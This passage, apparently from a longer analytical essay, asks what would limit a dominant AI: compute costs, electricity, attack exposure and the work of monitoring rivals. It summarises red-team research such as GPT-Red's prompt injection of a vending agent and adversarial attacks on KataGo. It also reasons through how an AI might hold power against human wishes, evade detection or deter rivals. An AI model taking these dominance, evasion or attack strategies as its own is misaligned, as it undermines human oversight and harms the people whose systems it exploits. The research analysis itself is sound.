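Defensive work of a given difficulty should also get cheaper. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest price of reaching a fixed score on five standard tests in mathematics, science and games fell about 13-fold a year. For example, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question in early 2025, and less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents.

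At that rate, a fixed defensive task that takes 20% of an AI's budget now would take only about 1.5% after one year. In the growth calculation, the AI would then lose most of a fifth of one year's growth to defence and very little afterwards. It would finish the decade with about 54 times its original compute instead of 58.

The decline may be slower for the work that matters. Roodman and Bye found that the price of reaching a given score falls 75-fold a year at first but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. At the slower rate, the task would take about 4% of the budget after a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an estimate of 3.23-fold a year for one mathematics benchmark, which would leave the task at about 6%. A commenter on Roodman and Bye's article points out that open-ended work also needs retries, checking and human approval, and expects its cost to fall much more slowly.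 Defence is probably work of this kind. Another commenter suspects that prices have fallen partly because AI companies are absorbing losses.

A more serious difficulty is that the task may not stay fixed, since rivals benefit from the same falling prices. Demand can also grow faster than efficiency. The energy used per AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year, according to the IEA, yet AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025 than the year before. People are using AI more and giving it harder tasks. Reasoning and agentic tasks can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as generating simple text.

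### Electricity and supply

Data centres of all kinds used about 485 terawatt-hours (485 billion kilowatt-hours) of electricity in 2025. In April 2026 the IEA projected that they would use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, around 3% of the world's electricity demand. By November it had raised the projection to 1,000 terawatt-hours, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*.

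AI accounts for only 3% of the world's electricity demand, but grid connections and equipment are scarce. Planned data centres in Northern Virginia, Texas, Denmark and Finland far exceed what the local grids can support, and the IEA expects developers not to build all of them. New transmission lines can take three to five times as long as a renewable power plant, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*. Some developers are turning to on-site gas plants, but turbines are also scarce, and a reliable plant needs 30–70% more capacity than the data centre uses. Memory for AI chips is likely to remain scarce until at least the end of 2027.

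These bottlenecks slow growth without stopping it. In April, the IEA projected that AI-focused data centres would triple their electricity use between 2025 and 2030, which is growth of about 25% a year. Ho and colleagues note that the energy efficiency of GPUs has been doubling roughly every 2.7 years, or rising about 29% a year. If both trends hold, the world's AI compute could grow by about 60% a year, so the 50% in the growth calculation is plausible for AI as a whole.

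A single holder's compute could grow faster than the total only if its share increased. This weakens the claim that an AI can avoid the trade-off by buying more compute. When chips are scarce, a holder that wants to replace the fifth of its compute it uses for defence has to outbid someone else for them.

### The Landauer limit

Physics sets a much more distant limit. Under Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information releases at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the absolute temperature. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, according to *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023). Ordinary chips cannot avoid releasing this heat, because their basic operations discard information. For example, one common logic gate takes in two bits and puts out one, so the output alone is not enough to work out the inputs.

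Switching a bit in a present-day chip takes about 10⁻¹⁷ joules, roughly 3,500 times the Landauer limit. *Quantum technologies need a Quantum Energy Initiative* (2021) attributes the gap partly to speed. A process can approach the limit only by running very slowly, and users want their results quickly.

Conventional chips will probably never close the whole gap. A transistor needs perhaps 10 to 100 times the minimum energy to store a bit reliably, and the wires between transistors use energy too. Ho and colleagues estimate that such chips could become about 200 times as efficient as the H100, give or take a factor of about five. At the past rate of improvement, they would reach that level in the mid-2040s. Reversible computers might go further, because they would keep enough information to reconstruct every input and so would not have to erase anything. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016)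 calls this the only way around the Landauer limit. Ho and colleagues leave it out of their estimate because it would require a radical change in chip design.

Brains seem to be far more efficient than chips. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* estimates that the human brain performs about 10¹⁶ calculations a second on 10 watts. That is around 700 times as many per joule as an H100 performs, although a brain's calculations are not directly comparable with a chip's. An AI compensates by using far more power than any animal could.

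### How compute could limit a dominant AI

If compute limits a dominant AI, the most likely reason is that the AI can't get more of it. An AI waiting years for a grid connection may have uses for more compute, in defence and elsewhere, that would easily repay their cost. Its compute budget is exhausted, and money alone may not fix that quickly. The shortage should ease as suppliers expand, and the IEA thinks electricity use could exceed its projections after 2030 if they do. A ceiling on chip efficiency would last longer, but an AI could still get more compute by using more energy.

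An AI could face diminishing returns on defence even with plenty of chips. It would presumably take compute from its least valuable work first, so each addition to defence would displace more valuable work than the last. If compute were cheaper, the AI could add more protection before the next addition stopped being worthwhile.

Using compute doesn't signal to an AI that it should quit a contest with rivals, but accumulated hardware damage would seriously limit it if replacements stopped arriving. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates at IBM of 2–5% a month, and many of the failures require repair by the vendor. If every failure were permanent and no spares came, half the hardware would be out of action after 14 to 34 months. The real decline would be slower, since a restart or a simple repair fixes many faults. A baboon's body does much of its own repair as long as he can find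 food, but an AI that held its position against the wishes of the people who make and install its chips could still face this problem, unless it could take over their work.

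## Exposure to attack compared with injury

Chips that fail by chance do an AI little harm while spares are available, because they fail at different times and engineers can plan for the average failure rate, but an adversary chooses what to hit and when. A system's attack surface is all the points where an adversary could deceive, damage, steal or take over the system. For a dominant AI, these would include every message it reads, the software it runs on, the files that store it, the people who operate it, the buildings that house it and the power lines that supply it.

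Animals and AIs both have weak points, but an animal's rival has to come close to reach them and may get bitten. This is presumably part of why an established alpha baboon can drive off most rivals by raising its eyebrows. Someone who attacks an AI over a network may be on another continent and can try again after each failure. A dominant AI's reputation might therefore protect it less than a dominant baboon's does.

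### Wounds, theft and capture

A wounded animal fights less well until it heals, but an AI can recover faster. If an attack destroys one machine, a backup can start on another. If the attack exploited a software flaw, engineers can often fix the flaw, and one fix can protect every copy.

A rival that steals a copy of an AI's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, gains a working version of the AI. An animal that bites an alpha does not gain the alpha's strength in this way. The theft leaves the original AI running as well as before, but the holder loses its lead, and a backup cannot restore that lead.

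An attacker can also take control of an AI and use it. The nearest animal parallel is a parasite that changes its host's behavior. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026) describes a small case at OpenAI, in which an automated attacker, also called GPT-Red, targeted an AI agent that ran a vending machine in the company's office. Without disabling the agent, the attacker got it to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new product worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order. The more a captured AI controls, the worse this is for its owner, who might prefer that the AI be destroyed.

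An attacker can deceive an AI without controlling anything. In an experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), an AI agent made a series of decisions about a world it could see only through the reports of four scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The reports overlapped, so the agent could in principle catch the lies, but nobody told it that a scout might be dishonest. At higher rates of lying, the accuracy of Anthropic's Sonnet models at choosing routes fell to 62%, while the more capable Mythos 5 stayed near 85%. Greater capability seems to help against this kind of attack, at least when three of the four scouts are honest.

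### Identical copies

Animals of one species share many weaknesses, but a bite wounds only the animal bitten. A flaw in an AI is more like susceptibility to an infection. Variation among the members of a population usually lets some of them escape an infection, but identical copies of an AI lack that variation.

Anthropic gives a harmless example of how similarly copies of a model can behave. Researchers simultaneously started 30 agents built on the same model and asked them to create a game together. Each had to name a branch, a separate line of work on the shared code, and 18 chose the same name. In another experiment, agents sharing a system with limited capacity all checked it constantly to try to get their own jobs through. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

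Neither result is a security failure, but both matter here because an attacker can reuse an attack on any copy that responds in the same way. Anthropic expects agents in the real world to vary more, since they will have different histories and will not all run on the same model. The copies of a single dominant AI would also have different histories, but they might all run on the same model.

Shared flaws change how losses are distributed more than they change the average loss. Suppose an AI runs ten copies, and each has a 10% chance of being lost in a given wave of attacks. If their flaws are unrelated, the AI loses one copy per wave on average, which it can plan for, and the chance of losing all ten at once is one in ten billion. If the copies are identical and an attack works on all of them or none, each wave has a 10% chance of destroying all ten. The average loss is still one copy per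 wave, but the chance of at least one total loss over ten waves is about 65%.

Flaws that differ from copy to copy require something like routine upkeep, but a flaw shared by every copy can end an AI's dominance. Backups don't fully solve the problem of shared flaws, because a restored copy has the same flaw until somebody finds and repairs it. A dominant AI could run several different systems, which would be harder to coordinate, but the record of Go programs suggests that systems from different developers can have the same weakness.

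### A superhuman player that loses to a weak one

A sufficiently skilled AI might not make the mistakes that attackers need. Go, a board game in which players place stones to surround territory, is the best test of this idea because programs have been far better than people at it for years. KataGo is the strongest Go program available to the public. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat it by two games to one, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026), but he started each game with a two-stone handicap in his favor. Son reports in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo* that this handicap is worth about 18 points. Shin had asked for it because he thought no human could beat AI in an even game.

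*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes a program trained solely to beat KataGo. The program played Go poorly enough that amateurs could beat it, but it won more than 97% of even games against KataGo at a superhuman setting by leading KataGo into serious blunders. Its training took less than 14% of the compute used to train KataGo.

Amateurs beat the attacker, which beat KataGo, which beat professionals who would easily beat the amateurs. Animal rankings mostly lack such loops. A dominant AI could similarly lose to a rival well below it in general ability, so watching only its closest competitors would not protect it.

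The researchers' first attacker used even less compute, only 0.13% of the amount used to train KataGo. It won 99.9% of games, but only when KataGo played without search, choosing moves without looking ahead. The researchers blocked this attack with a simple rule that left KataGo about as strong as before. They then trained a new attacker against the repaired program and found the more serious flaw. The new attacker still won 72% of games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, far more than it needs to outplay any human.

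The same attack also worked on ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai, Golaxy and FineArt, according to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. Tony Wang has pointed out that Go programs used to share other weaknesses, which developers removed with targeted fixes. He suspects that programs that learn in similar ways develop similar rules of thumb, with similar gaps.

### Three defences

KataGo's developers had not designed it to resist this kind of attack, so a determined defender might have done better. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, and they had good reasons to expect success. KataGo was already far better than any human. Its opponents can only make legal moves, so they have far fewer ways to attack it than they would a system that reads arbitrary text. Resisting an opponent's tricks is also part of playing Go well, so training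 for it need not weaken other skills. And the defenders knew that the attack exploited KataGo's tendency to misjudge groups of stones that form a closed ring, a mistake that people can easily teach a novice to avoid.

As a first defence, from December 2022 KataGo's developer started a small fraction of the program's training games from positions like those the attacker had exploited. The resulting program never lost to the original attacker. But when Tseng and colleagues trained that attacker further, using 8% of the compute used for the defence, it won 92% of its games. They also trained an attacker that found a flaw unrelated to rings, using 6% as much compute as the defender. After the developer added examples of the new attacks to KataGo's training, the researchers found another attack that worked.

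For the second defence, the researchers ran nine rounds in which an attacker looked for a flaw and the defender learned to resist it. The third was a new Go program that used a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case the older design had caused the flaws.

None of the three defenses withstood newly trained attackers. The results depended on how many positions the defender examined before each move. The Go program KataGo is superhuman when it examines about 64 or more.

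| Defence | Positions examined per move | New attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Practice, 2023 version | 512 | 91% |
| Practice, 2023 version | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice, 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds, attacker trained afresh | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds, same attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Nine rounds, attacker from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Different network | 65,536 | 78% |

The attacker that won 81% of games had trained with less than 5% of the defender's compute. Its win rate fell to 4% when the defender looked further ahead, which is the most encouraging result in the study. Deeper search also makes the defender harder to attack, since training an attacker to beat a defender that searches four times as deeply took slightly more than four times the compute. But the defender needs extra compute for every move of every game, whereas the attacker only has to be trained once.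 The attacker from the final round, which had 26% of the defender's training compute, still won 42% of games against very deep search.

The figures of 5% and 26% overstate how much compute defence takes, because they compare the attacker's training with all the training that made the defender good at Go, a skill it needs anyway. In the nine rounds, finding new attacks took 18 times as much compute as learning to resist them, so repairing a known flaw takes comparatively little. A defender can search for flaws itself, or it can let its rivals find them and repair each one after a defeat, which is tolerable in a board game.

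In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the study, KataGo's developer explains why flaws kept turning up. The program learned by playing itself, and rings of stones are rare in such games, so it had too few examples to learn them well. Ring positions also vary enormously, and what the program learns from one doesn't reliably carry over to the next. An attacker that has found one or two gaps has no reason to look for more, so repairing those gaps leaves the others open.

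Tseng and colleagues expect the problem to be harder for an AI in the wider world, because it would meet many more kinds of rare situation than a Go program does. However, their experiments favored the attackers, who could play against a copy of the defender as often as they liked, while the defender did not learn between games. A holder that kept its model secret and updated it after each attack would be a harder target. Secrecy is only a partial defense, because the original attack beat some programs it had never trained against, and human experts could learn to carry it out.

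### Later results on trained game players

Tseng and colleagues suggested that training against a varied population of opponents might expose flaws that self-play misses. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares such methods with simpler ones in a two-player contest. Population training helped somewhat, but every finished player eventually lost more than half the time to an attacker trained against it. None of the methods tested came close to a strategy that no opponent can exploit.

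*When Actions Disappear* (2026) examines agents that learned small poker games and other tasks by self-play. The adversary can remove some of the agent's options, which a Go player cannot do. In one family of poker games, a well-aimed removal did 2.2 times as much damage as a random one when the game had 50 possible states, and 4.8 times as much when it had 5,531. The agents did not recover with further training. These games are tiny, so the trend may not continue in larger ones, but it does not support the idea that agents in more complex settings become harder to attack.

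### Attack and defence in language models

Language models can be attacked in many more ways than Go programs, since anyone who can give one text can try to mislead it. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) measured how much compute attackers and defenders need. The models came from two families, one ranging from 7.6 million to about 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and the other going up to 14 billion. Most of the tasks were simple judgements, such as whether an email is spam. The attackers altered the text to make the model answer wrongly, and the defenders trained the model on altered examples.

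A model's size alone did not reliably protect it from attack. When models judged whether film reviews were positive, nearly every attack succeeded against the smallest model in one family, but fewer than a fifth succeeded against the largest. In the spam task, however, one model was more vulnerable than another that was a fiftieth of its size.

Training against attacks helped, but at every model size an attacker could overcome the extra protection with a proportionally smaller increase in compute than the defender's. If A is the compute an attacker needs for a 2% success rate and D is the compute the defender has used, Howe and colleagues' results correspond roughly to A = cDˢ, where *c* is a constant and *s* is below 1. If *s* were 0.5, for example, a defender that quadrupled its compute would only force the attacker to double its own.

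The constant *c* was higher in larger models, so attacks on them started out needing more compute, which is why Howe and colleagues think defence could eventually win. With *s* at 0.5, an attack takes more compute than the defence as long as D is less than *c*², so a tenfold rise in *c* would make that range a hundred times larger. They did not find a model large enough to give the defender the advantage, but their largest models were small even for 2025. Their attackers also needed compute for each text they altered, whereas a defender trains once and every copy benefits. A defender that faces many attacks could therefore use less compute in total than its attackers, even though the compute needed for each attack grows more slowly than the compute used for defence.

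More recent work has made larger gains by training an attacker and a defender together. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025), this cut the success rates of three standard attacks from 45% to 7%, 49% to 10%, and 62% to 25%. As in Go, the defence carried over less well to unfamiliar attacks. The third attack, whose success rate fell least in relative terms, does not produce readable text, and the training had not focused on attacks of that kind.

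OpenAI has taken the same approach much further. Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-Red against a varied group of defenders while they learned to resist it. GPT-Red specialized in prompt injection, in which an outsider plants instructions in material that an AI agent reads. Its training used about as much compute as the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) of OpenAI's recent production models. GPT-Red found working attacks on every earlier model in the GPT-5 series, and OpenAI then used its attacks to train GPT-5.6.

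Each successive model that OpenAI tested was more resistant to attack. Against GPT-5.6, GPT-Red's attempts succeeded less than 4% of the time in a set of scenarios that neither had trained on, and GPT-5.6 resisted every attack in a collection written by people. It also resisted 95.9% of one particularly difficult type of attack, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1. But when the researchers held back whole categories of strong attacks and tasks from its training, it resisted between just over half and 89%.

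This is the best evidence that a defender can improve quickly by spending more, and it comes from a system with a far larger attack surface than KataGo's. It has not yet passed the test that defeated the Go defences. GPT-Red could adjust its attacks on GPT-5.6 by trial and error, but it had trained against models only up to GPT-5.5. In Go, the hardened program also did well against the attackers it knew, and it failed when Tseng and colleagues trained new ones specifically to beat it. Wallace and colleagues themselves describe robustness as "far from solved". (Their tests do leave out the safeguards that surround a model in a real product, so actual attackers should succeed less often.)

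Even a 4% success rate is high for an AI that many people want to attack. If each attempt had an independent 4% chance, 17 attempts would give an even chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, since a model that resists one attack will probably resist similar ones, but a dominant AI would face many more than 17 attempts.

*AutoDojo* (2026), a test of defences against prompt injection, suggests that better detection may never be enough, because an attacker can study the defence in place and adapt to it, and so "always moves last". The two defences that held up best restricted which sources could supply the details of an action, rather than trying to recognise malicious text. An agent with such a defence might, for example, accept a bank account number from its user but never from a web page. This reduces the attack surface, but it also rules out some useful work, such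 as paying an invoice that arrives by email.

### Sabotage

An attack on buildings and power supplies resembles a wound more closely than an attack on software does. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a state seeking dominance in AI would have to expect sabotage by its rivals, from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. They think the threat already deters such attempts because sabotage would be so easy, and they call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence.

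Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney disagree in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025). Rivals may not be able to see how far a project has advanced, and they can't be confident that an attack would stop it. A nuclear power can be fairly sure what its missiles would do to a city, but how long a damaged AI project would take to recover is much harder to predict, particularly if copies of the model exist elsewhere.

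The objection is stronger against the claim that sabotage deters a holder than against the claim that it harms one. A delay can be enough to change who leads. If a holder has twice its rival's compute and a strike destroys half of it, the two are level. Backups would preserve the model, but the holder would still have to replace the machines that run it. At the 50% annual growth assumed earlier, that would take about a year and eight months, and longer if the holder had to wait for new electrical transformers or a grid connection.

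A holder could spread its compute over many sites so that no single strike destroyed much of it, but it would then have more sites to protect and more connections for an attacker to target. Alternatively, it could harden a few sites and guard them heavily. Either way, it would pay more for each unit of compute, and whether it bought less would depend on how much it valued an additional unit.

### When exposure would limit a holder

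OpenAI's spending on GPT-Red looks like upkeep. It is large and will recur, since each new model needs training against stronger attackers, but OpenAI has kept releasing models. Without attackers, a dominant AI in this position would be better off but would behave much the same. An AI is most likely to be in this position if it finds most of its flaws before its rivals do and the attacks it misses disable only a few machines.

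A dominant AI could lose its position if all its copies shared a flaw and an attacker used it to take control. KataGo could lose a thousand games and return after a repair, but an AI that has lost control of its own systems may be unable to order one. The Go results suggest that such an attack could succeed even against an AI far more skilled than its rivals, although a wide capability gap might leave fewer rivals able to find the flaw.

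A cautious holder might also refuse useful connections because each one gives attackers another way in. How much it refuses would depend on how much it has to lose. Suppose each new connection brings in 1 unit of value and adds a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing everything. A holder with 500 units should accept, because its expected loss is 0.5 units. A holder with 5,000 should refuse, because its expected loss is 5 units. This expected loss grows with the holder's holdings, unlike the guarding cost in the earlier model, which fell with capability.

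The calculation changes if the holder can recover from an attack. If backups and reliable control over its hardware kept the loss from a successful attack at 50 units, whatever the holder's size, the expected loss from each connection would be 0.05 units. Both holders would then accept the connection and the occasional need to recover.

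## Watching and excluding rivals

A dominant AI that connects to other agents needs a way to notice when one of them turns against it. Animals do this by guarding, which is demanding for three reasons. The guard has to be present, so a male baboon following a fertile female misses meals. He can watch only one place at a time. A rival he has driven off can come back, so he has to keep watching.

An AI can watch many places at once by running as many watchers as its compute allows. These watchers may still interfere with other work, as when Anthropic's agents flooded a shared system by constantly checking it.

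An AI doesn't have to be near a rival to watch it, but it does need a source of information, such as a camera or a record of the rival's messages. It might see everything that happens on its own servers and almost nothing on a rival's private machines, whereas a baboon's rival has to come within sight.

Beaten rivals returning could be a smaller problem for a dominant AI than for a dominant animal, because the AI can cancel the password, key or permission that a rival depends on. A baboon can chase another male away, but that male can still walk back. The problem could also be larger for an AI, because a defeated rival might restart from a backup with no injuries and under a different name.

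### How often a holder must check

Suppose a rival has one chance per period to take something from the holder. The rival gains g if the holder doesn't notice, and loses F if the holder catches it. The holder checks a fraction q of these chances, and each check detects an attempt with probability d. The holder therefore catches an attempt with probability qd, and the rival's expected gain from trying is

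(1 − qd)g − qdF.

This falls to zero when q = g/(d(g + F)), so the holder has to check at least that often to deter the rival. *Inspection and crime prevention* (Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang, 2013) gives the same threshold for a general inspection game, a model of an authority and someone tempted to break its rules.

If the rival gains 1 when it succeeds, the required checking rates are:

| Chance that a check detects an attempt | Rate needed if the rival loses 9 | Rate needed if the rival loses 99 |
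|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 1% |
| 50% | 20% | 2% |
| 10% | 100% | 10% |
| 5% | 200% | 20% |

A rate of 200% is impossible here, because the holder can check each chance only once. If it checks every time and detects 5% of attempts, a rival that would lose 9 if caught still expects to gain 0.5 from each attempt (0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 9), so no amount of checking deters it.

An AI with many watchers could assign several to the same rival. If their mistakes were unrelated, three watchers that each detect 5% of attempts would together detect about 14%, which is enough to deter a rival with 9 to lose. But a thousand identical copies with the same blind spots may detect no more than one does. Extra copies therefore help an AI watch more places, but they may not help it detect a well-disguised attempt.

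A heavier penalty can make up for poor detection, as the last column of the table shows. However, a rival can't lose more than it has, and a small rival may have little.

False alarms also weaken deterrence, because a rival that may be punished even if it behaves has less reason to behave. If a check wrongly condemns an innocent rival with probability a, the required checking rate becomes g/(d(g + F) − aF). For checks that detect half of all attempts and a penalty of 9, a false alarm rate of 10% raises the required rate from 20% to 24%. At a false alarm rate of 45%, the required rate exceeds 100%, so even constant checking would not deter the rival.

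The total number of checks grows with the number of rivals. *Inspection games in a mean field setting* (2015) describes a model in which adding or removing people under inspection doesn't change any one person's best strategy, provided that they don't interact. At an inspection rate of 20%, five such rivals require one check per period, which a single animal might manage, while 1,000 require 200.

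Rivals that work together are harder to watch. Among 100 rivals there are 4,950 possible pairs, so checking pairs at the same 20% rate would take 990 checks per period instead of 20. Reading the rivals' messages might not be enough to detect cooperation. In a pricing experiment, Anthropic had between three and eight agents sell the same goods, each seeking its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When they had no channel, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by watching the public listings.

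A holder that can't make enough checks has to decide how to divide them. Kolokoltsov and colleagues describe a result by Avenhaus and Kilgour for an inspector watching two parties. If doubling the effort put into one party more than doubles the chance of catching it, the inspector should pick one at random and concentrate on it. If each increase in effort adds less to that chance, the inspector should watch both.

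### Why rivals may keep trying

The threshold is how much checking would deter a rival, but the holder may not want to keep checking that much. Once nobody cheats, checks use resources without catching anyone. Suppose a perfect check uses 1 unit of resources and catching a cheat is worth 10 units to the holder. When fewer than 10% of rivals cheat, checking uses more than it gains, so the holder checks less and cheating becomes worthwhile again.

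In the classical solution to the inspection game, neither side can do better by changing its own behavior, and some cheating continues. In the version that *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) analyses, the share of cheats depends only on what inspectors lose by checking and gain by catching a cheat. A heavier penalty therefore reduces checking but not cheating. For a dominant AI, harsh punishment would then reduce the amount of monitoring but not the number of challenges.

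Ishikawa and Fontanari find that penalties matter again in finite populations whose members copy more successful peers. Chance eventually eliminates either crime or honesty. Crime is more likely to disappear when penalties are heavy or barely larger than the gain from crime, and least likely when they are moderate. But when inspectors are extremely rare compared with citizens, the penalty stops mattering. If crime starts out too rare for inspection to be worthwhile, the population ends up consisting entirely of criminals, presumably because the few inspectors soon stop inspecting. A holder facing many rivals could make the same mistake if it watched them less whenever challenges became rare.

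An agent that plans ahead could avoid this by committing to a checking rate. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) analyses an inspector with a fixed number of inspections to spread over a larger number of periods. If the inspector can commit to a random schedule, the other party obeys the rules as long as inspections remain. An AI might commit more convincingly than a person by running a fixed program that rivals can examine. The program would have to keep the times of the checks unpredictable, and letting rivals examine it would also help them look for flaws.

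### The Stasi and the dictator's dilemma

Using people to watch other people takes a very large staff. By 1988 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had 91,015 full-time employees and 189,000 unofficial collaborators, according to the BStU, the archive that holds its files. That is one full-time employee for every 176 of the country's roughly 16 million people, or one watcher for every 57 if collaborators are counted. DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008) reports that the informers' main motive was political ideology, so money alone might not have recruited as many.

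Even this staff was small by the inspection model's standards. If each watcher made one perfect check per period, the Stasi could check less than 2% of the population at a time. To deter everyone at that rate, the penalty would have to be at least 56 times the gain from disobedience. The comparison is crude, since one informer could watch a whole office, but it may help explain why a state that relies on human watchers also needs people to fear punishment.

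Citizens occupied the Stasi's offices in Erfurt on 4 December 1989 and stormed its Berlin headquarters on 15 January 1990. The ruling party was losing power for many other reasons, including the loss of Soviet support, so it is hard to tell how much the surveillance itself contributed to its failure.

Fear can also deprive a ruler of information. Wintrobe (1998), in *The Dictator's Dilemma*, points out that dictators can't know whether people admire them or only pretend to. The emperor Nero, for example, was proud of his lyre playing. When Greek cities sent him every prize they had for it, he concluded that only the Greeks really listened to music. Wintrobe argues that the more people fear a ruler, the less they tell him, and the more reason he has to feel insecure.

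*Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Nicolae Ceauşescu, the communist ruler of Romania. In 1968 a crowd in central Bucharest cheered him when he condemned the invasion of Czechoslovakia. In late 1989 he addressed another crowd from a balcony there, and it jeered. He is visibly shocked in the video, and he died four days later.

Gehlbach and colleagues doubt that repression always makes a ruler less secure. In their model, an opposition can remove a ruler only if he is unpopular and hasn't called out his security forces. Harsher repression makes the support people show in public a less reliable sign of his popularity, but it also makes the forces cheaper to use, since he is already paying them.

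Suppose a ruler has a 30% chance of being popular, and crowds always cheer a popular ruler. If they cheer an unpopular one only 10% of the time, hearing cheers raises the chance that he is popular to 81%. If fear makes them cheer an unpopular ruler 90% of the time, the chance rises only to 32%, so he learns almost nothing from the cheers.

In the mildest regimes, the opposition also believes the cheers and stays quiet. In some moderately repressive regimes, the ruler takes the risk of assuming the cheers are sincere and sometimes loses power, as Ceauşescu did. In the harshest regimes, the ruler calls out his forces every time because he can't tell whether there is a threat. He sometimes does so needlessly, but he stays in power.

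A dominant AI that could watch its rivals with little effort might behave like the ruler of the harshest regime and check everybody all the time. In the model, this works because calling out the forces always succeeds. In practice, checks can fail, and may fail more often as rivals learn to hide. Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023) quotes a study of Chinese censorship by Eddie Yang, who found that AI censors became less accurate where there had been more censorship and repression. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) explains that people in a repressive state censor themselves or use puns, euphemisms and other coded language. The AI censors then have fewer examples to learn from.

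The inspection model can include this effect. Suppose a check detects 50% of attempts when checks are very rare, and this share falls linearly to zero as the checking rate approaches 100%. With a gain of 1 and a penalty of 9, the holder needs a checking rate of about 28% to deter rivals, instead of 20%. Above about 72%, deterrence fails again because rivals hide so well that the extra checks don't make up for it. The linear decline is an assumption, but any holder whose rivals respond this strongly could do worse by watching more.

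Automated watching can still work. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) compared unrest across China with government purchases of facial-recognition AI. Local unrest led to more purchases, and the purchases reduced later unrest. A camera can recognise a protester who hides their views from officials, which may be why this kind of watching suffers less from the dictator's problem. But it finds people after they have appeared in public, and fewer protests don't necessarily mean fewer people are discontented.

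### Hierarchies among learning agents

A dominant AI would need fewer watchers if its rivals usually yielded without a contest, as lower-ranking animals often do. In *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Rachum, Nakar and colleagues (2024) tested whether such yielding could emerge among artificial agents that had no instinct for it. They trained 300 groups of six agents on Chicken Coop, their version of the game of Chicken. In each round, the agents were paired at random, and each chose to be aggressive ("hawk") or to yield ("dove"). The only information an agent received was its opponent's identity.

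A hawk that met a dove gained 5 points, and the dove lost 2. Two doves gained nothing. Two hawks lost 10 each, and aggression had no other penalty. The agents learned by trial and error to increase their own scores, and the researchers gave them no reward for rank.

Stable hierarchies formed anyway. In each pair, one agent came to play hawk nearly always and the other came to play dove. Which agent became dominant seemed arbitrary. The 300 groups produced 248 different hierarchies, and the most common one appeared in only three groups. Only 17 of the 248 contained a loop, in which A dominates B, B dominates C and C dominates A. The pattern resembled published observations of hens and mice, although for the mice the researchers chose the learning rate that gave the closest match.

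Once a hierarchy had formed, each agent enforced its part of it. A subordinate that played hawk usually met another hawk and lost 10. Given the payoffs, defiance is worthwhile only if the dominant agent yields more than about 62% of the time, so even fairly lax enforcement deters it.

Hierarchies could also outlast most of their members. When the researchers put two experienced agents in a group with four untrained ones, the newcomers typically reproduced 80% of the relationships of the four agents they replaced.

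In the game, a dominant agent doesn't have to patrol, miss meals or use compute to watch rivals, and a higher rank always brings a higher reward. Rachum and colleagues themselves suggest adding a penalty for being dominant. The experiment therefore shows that rank can form without a body, but it doesn't show that an agent can keep its rank without effort or loss.

The payoffs show how large an upkeep would have to be to make a dominant agent yield. Suppose an agent lost an extra amount, its upkeep, each round it played hawk. Against an opponent that always yields, hawk earns 5 minus the upkeep, and dove earns nothing. An upkeep of 3 would reduce the agent's payoff to 2, but it would still do better by playing hawk and would stay dominant. If the upkeep were 6, hawk would earn -1, so the agent would do better to yield and would give up its position.

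Rank also depended on recognizing opponents. The researchers randomly replaced some of the information about the opponent's identity, and the more they replaced, the weaker the dominance relationships became. An AI that can change its name or run under many accounts could weaken a hierarchy in the same way, because its rivals would not recognize which AI to yield to and a dominant AI would not recognize rivals it had already beaten.

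Language models sometimes defer to a partner with a higher-ranking job title, without any prior conflict. In *Status Hierarchies in Language Models*, Barkett (2026) had pairs of models rate the sentiment of film reviews, then showed each model its partner's rating and let it revise its own. When both were the same OpenAI model, one labelled a senior expert and the other a junior trainee, the junior moved towards its partner's rating in 59% of trials and the senior in 24%.

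Capability mattered more than the label when the two models differed. The weaker model deferred in about three-quarters of trials whatever its title, while calling the stronger model senior cut its deference to 37%. The models were small or old, and they lost nothing by changing a film rating, so they might yield less readily over a resource they needed.

### Three agents and one server

In August 2026, Anthropic tested a conflict with more at stake. In each episode, three copies of the same model had orders to translate the same Python program, which ran on a shared server, but each had to use a different language. None of them knew at first that the others existed. The researchers watched for four hours and ran 120 episodes for each model.

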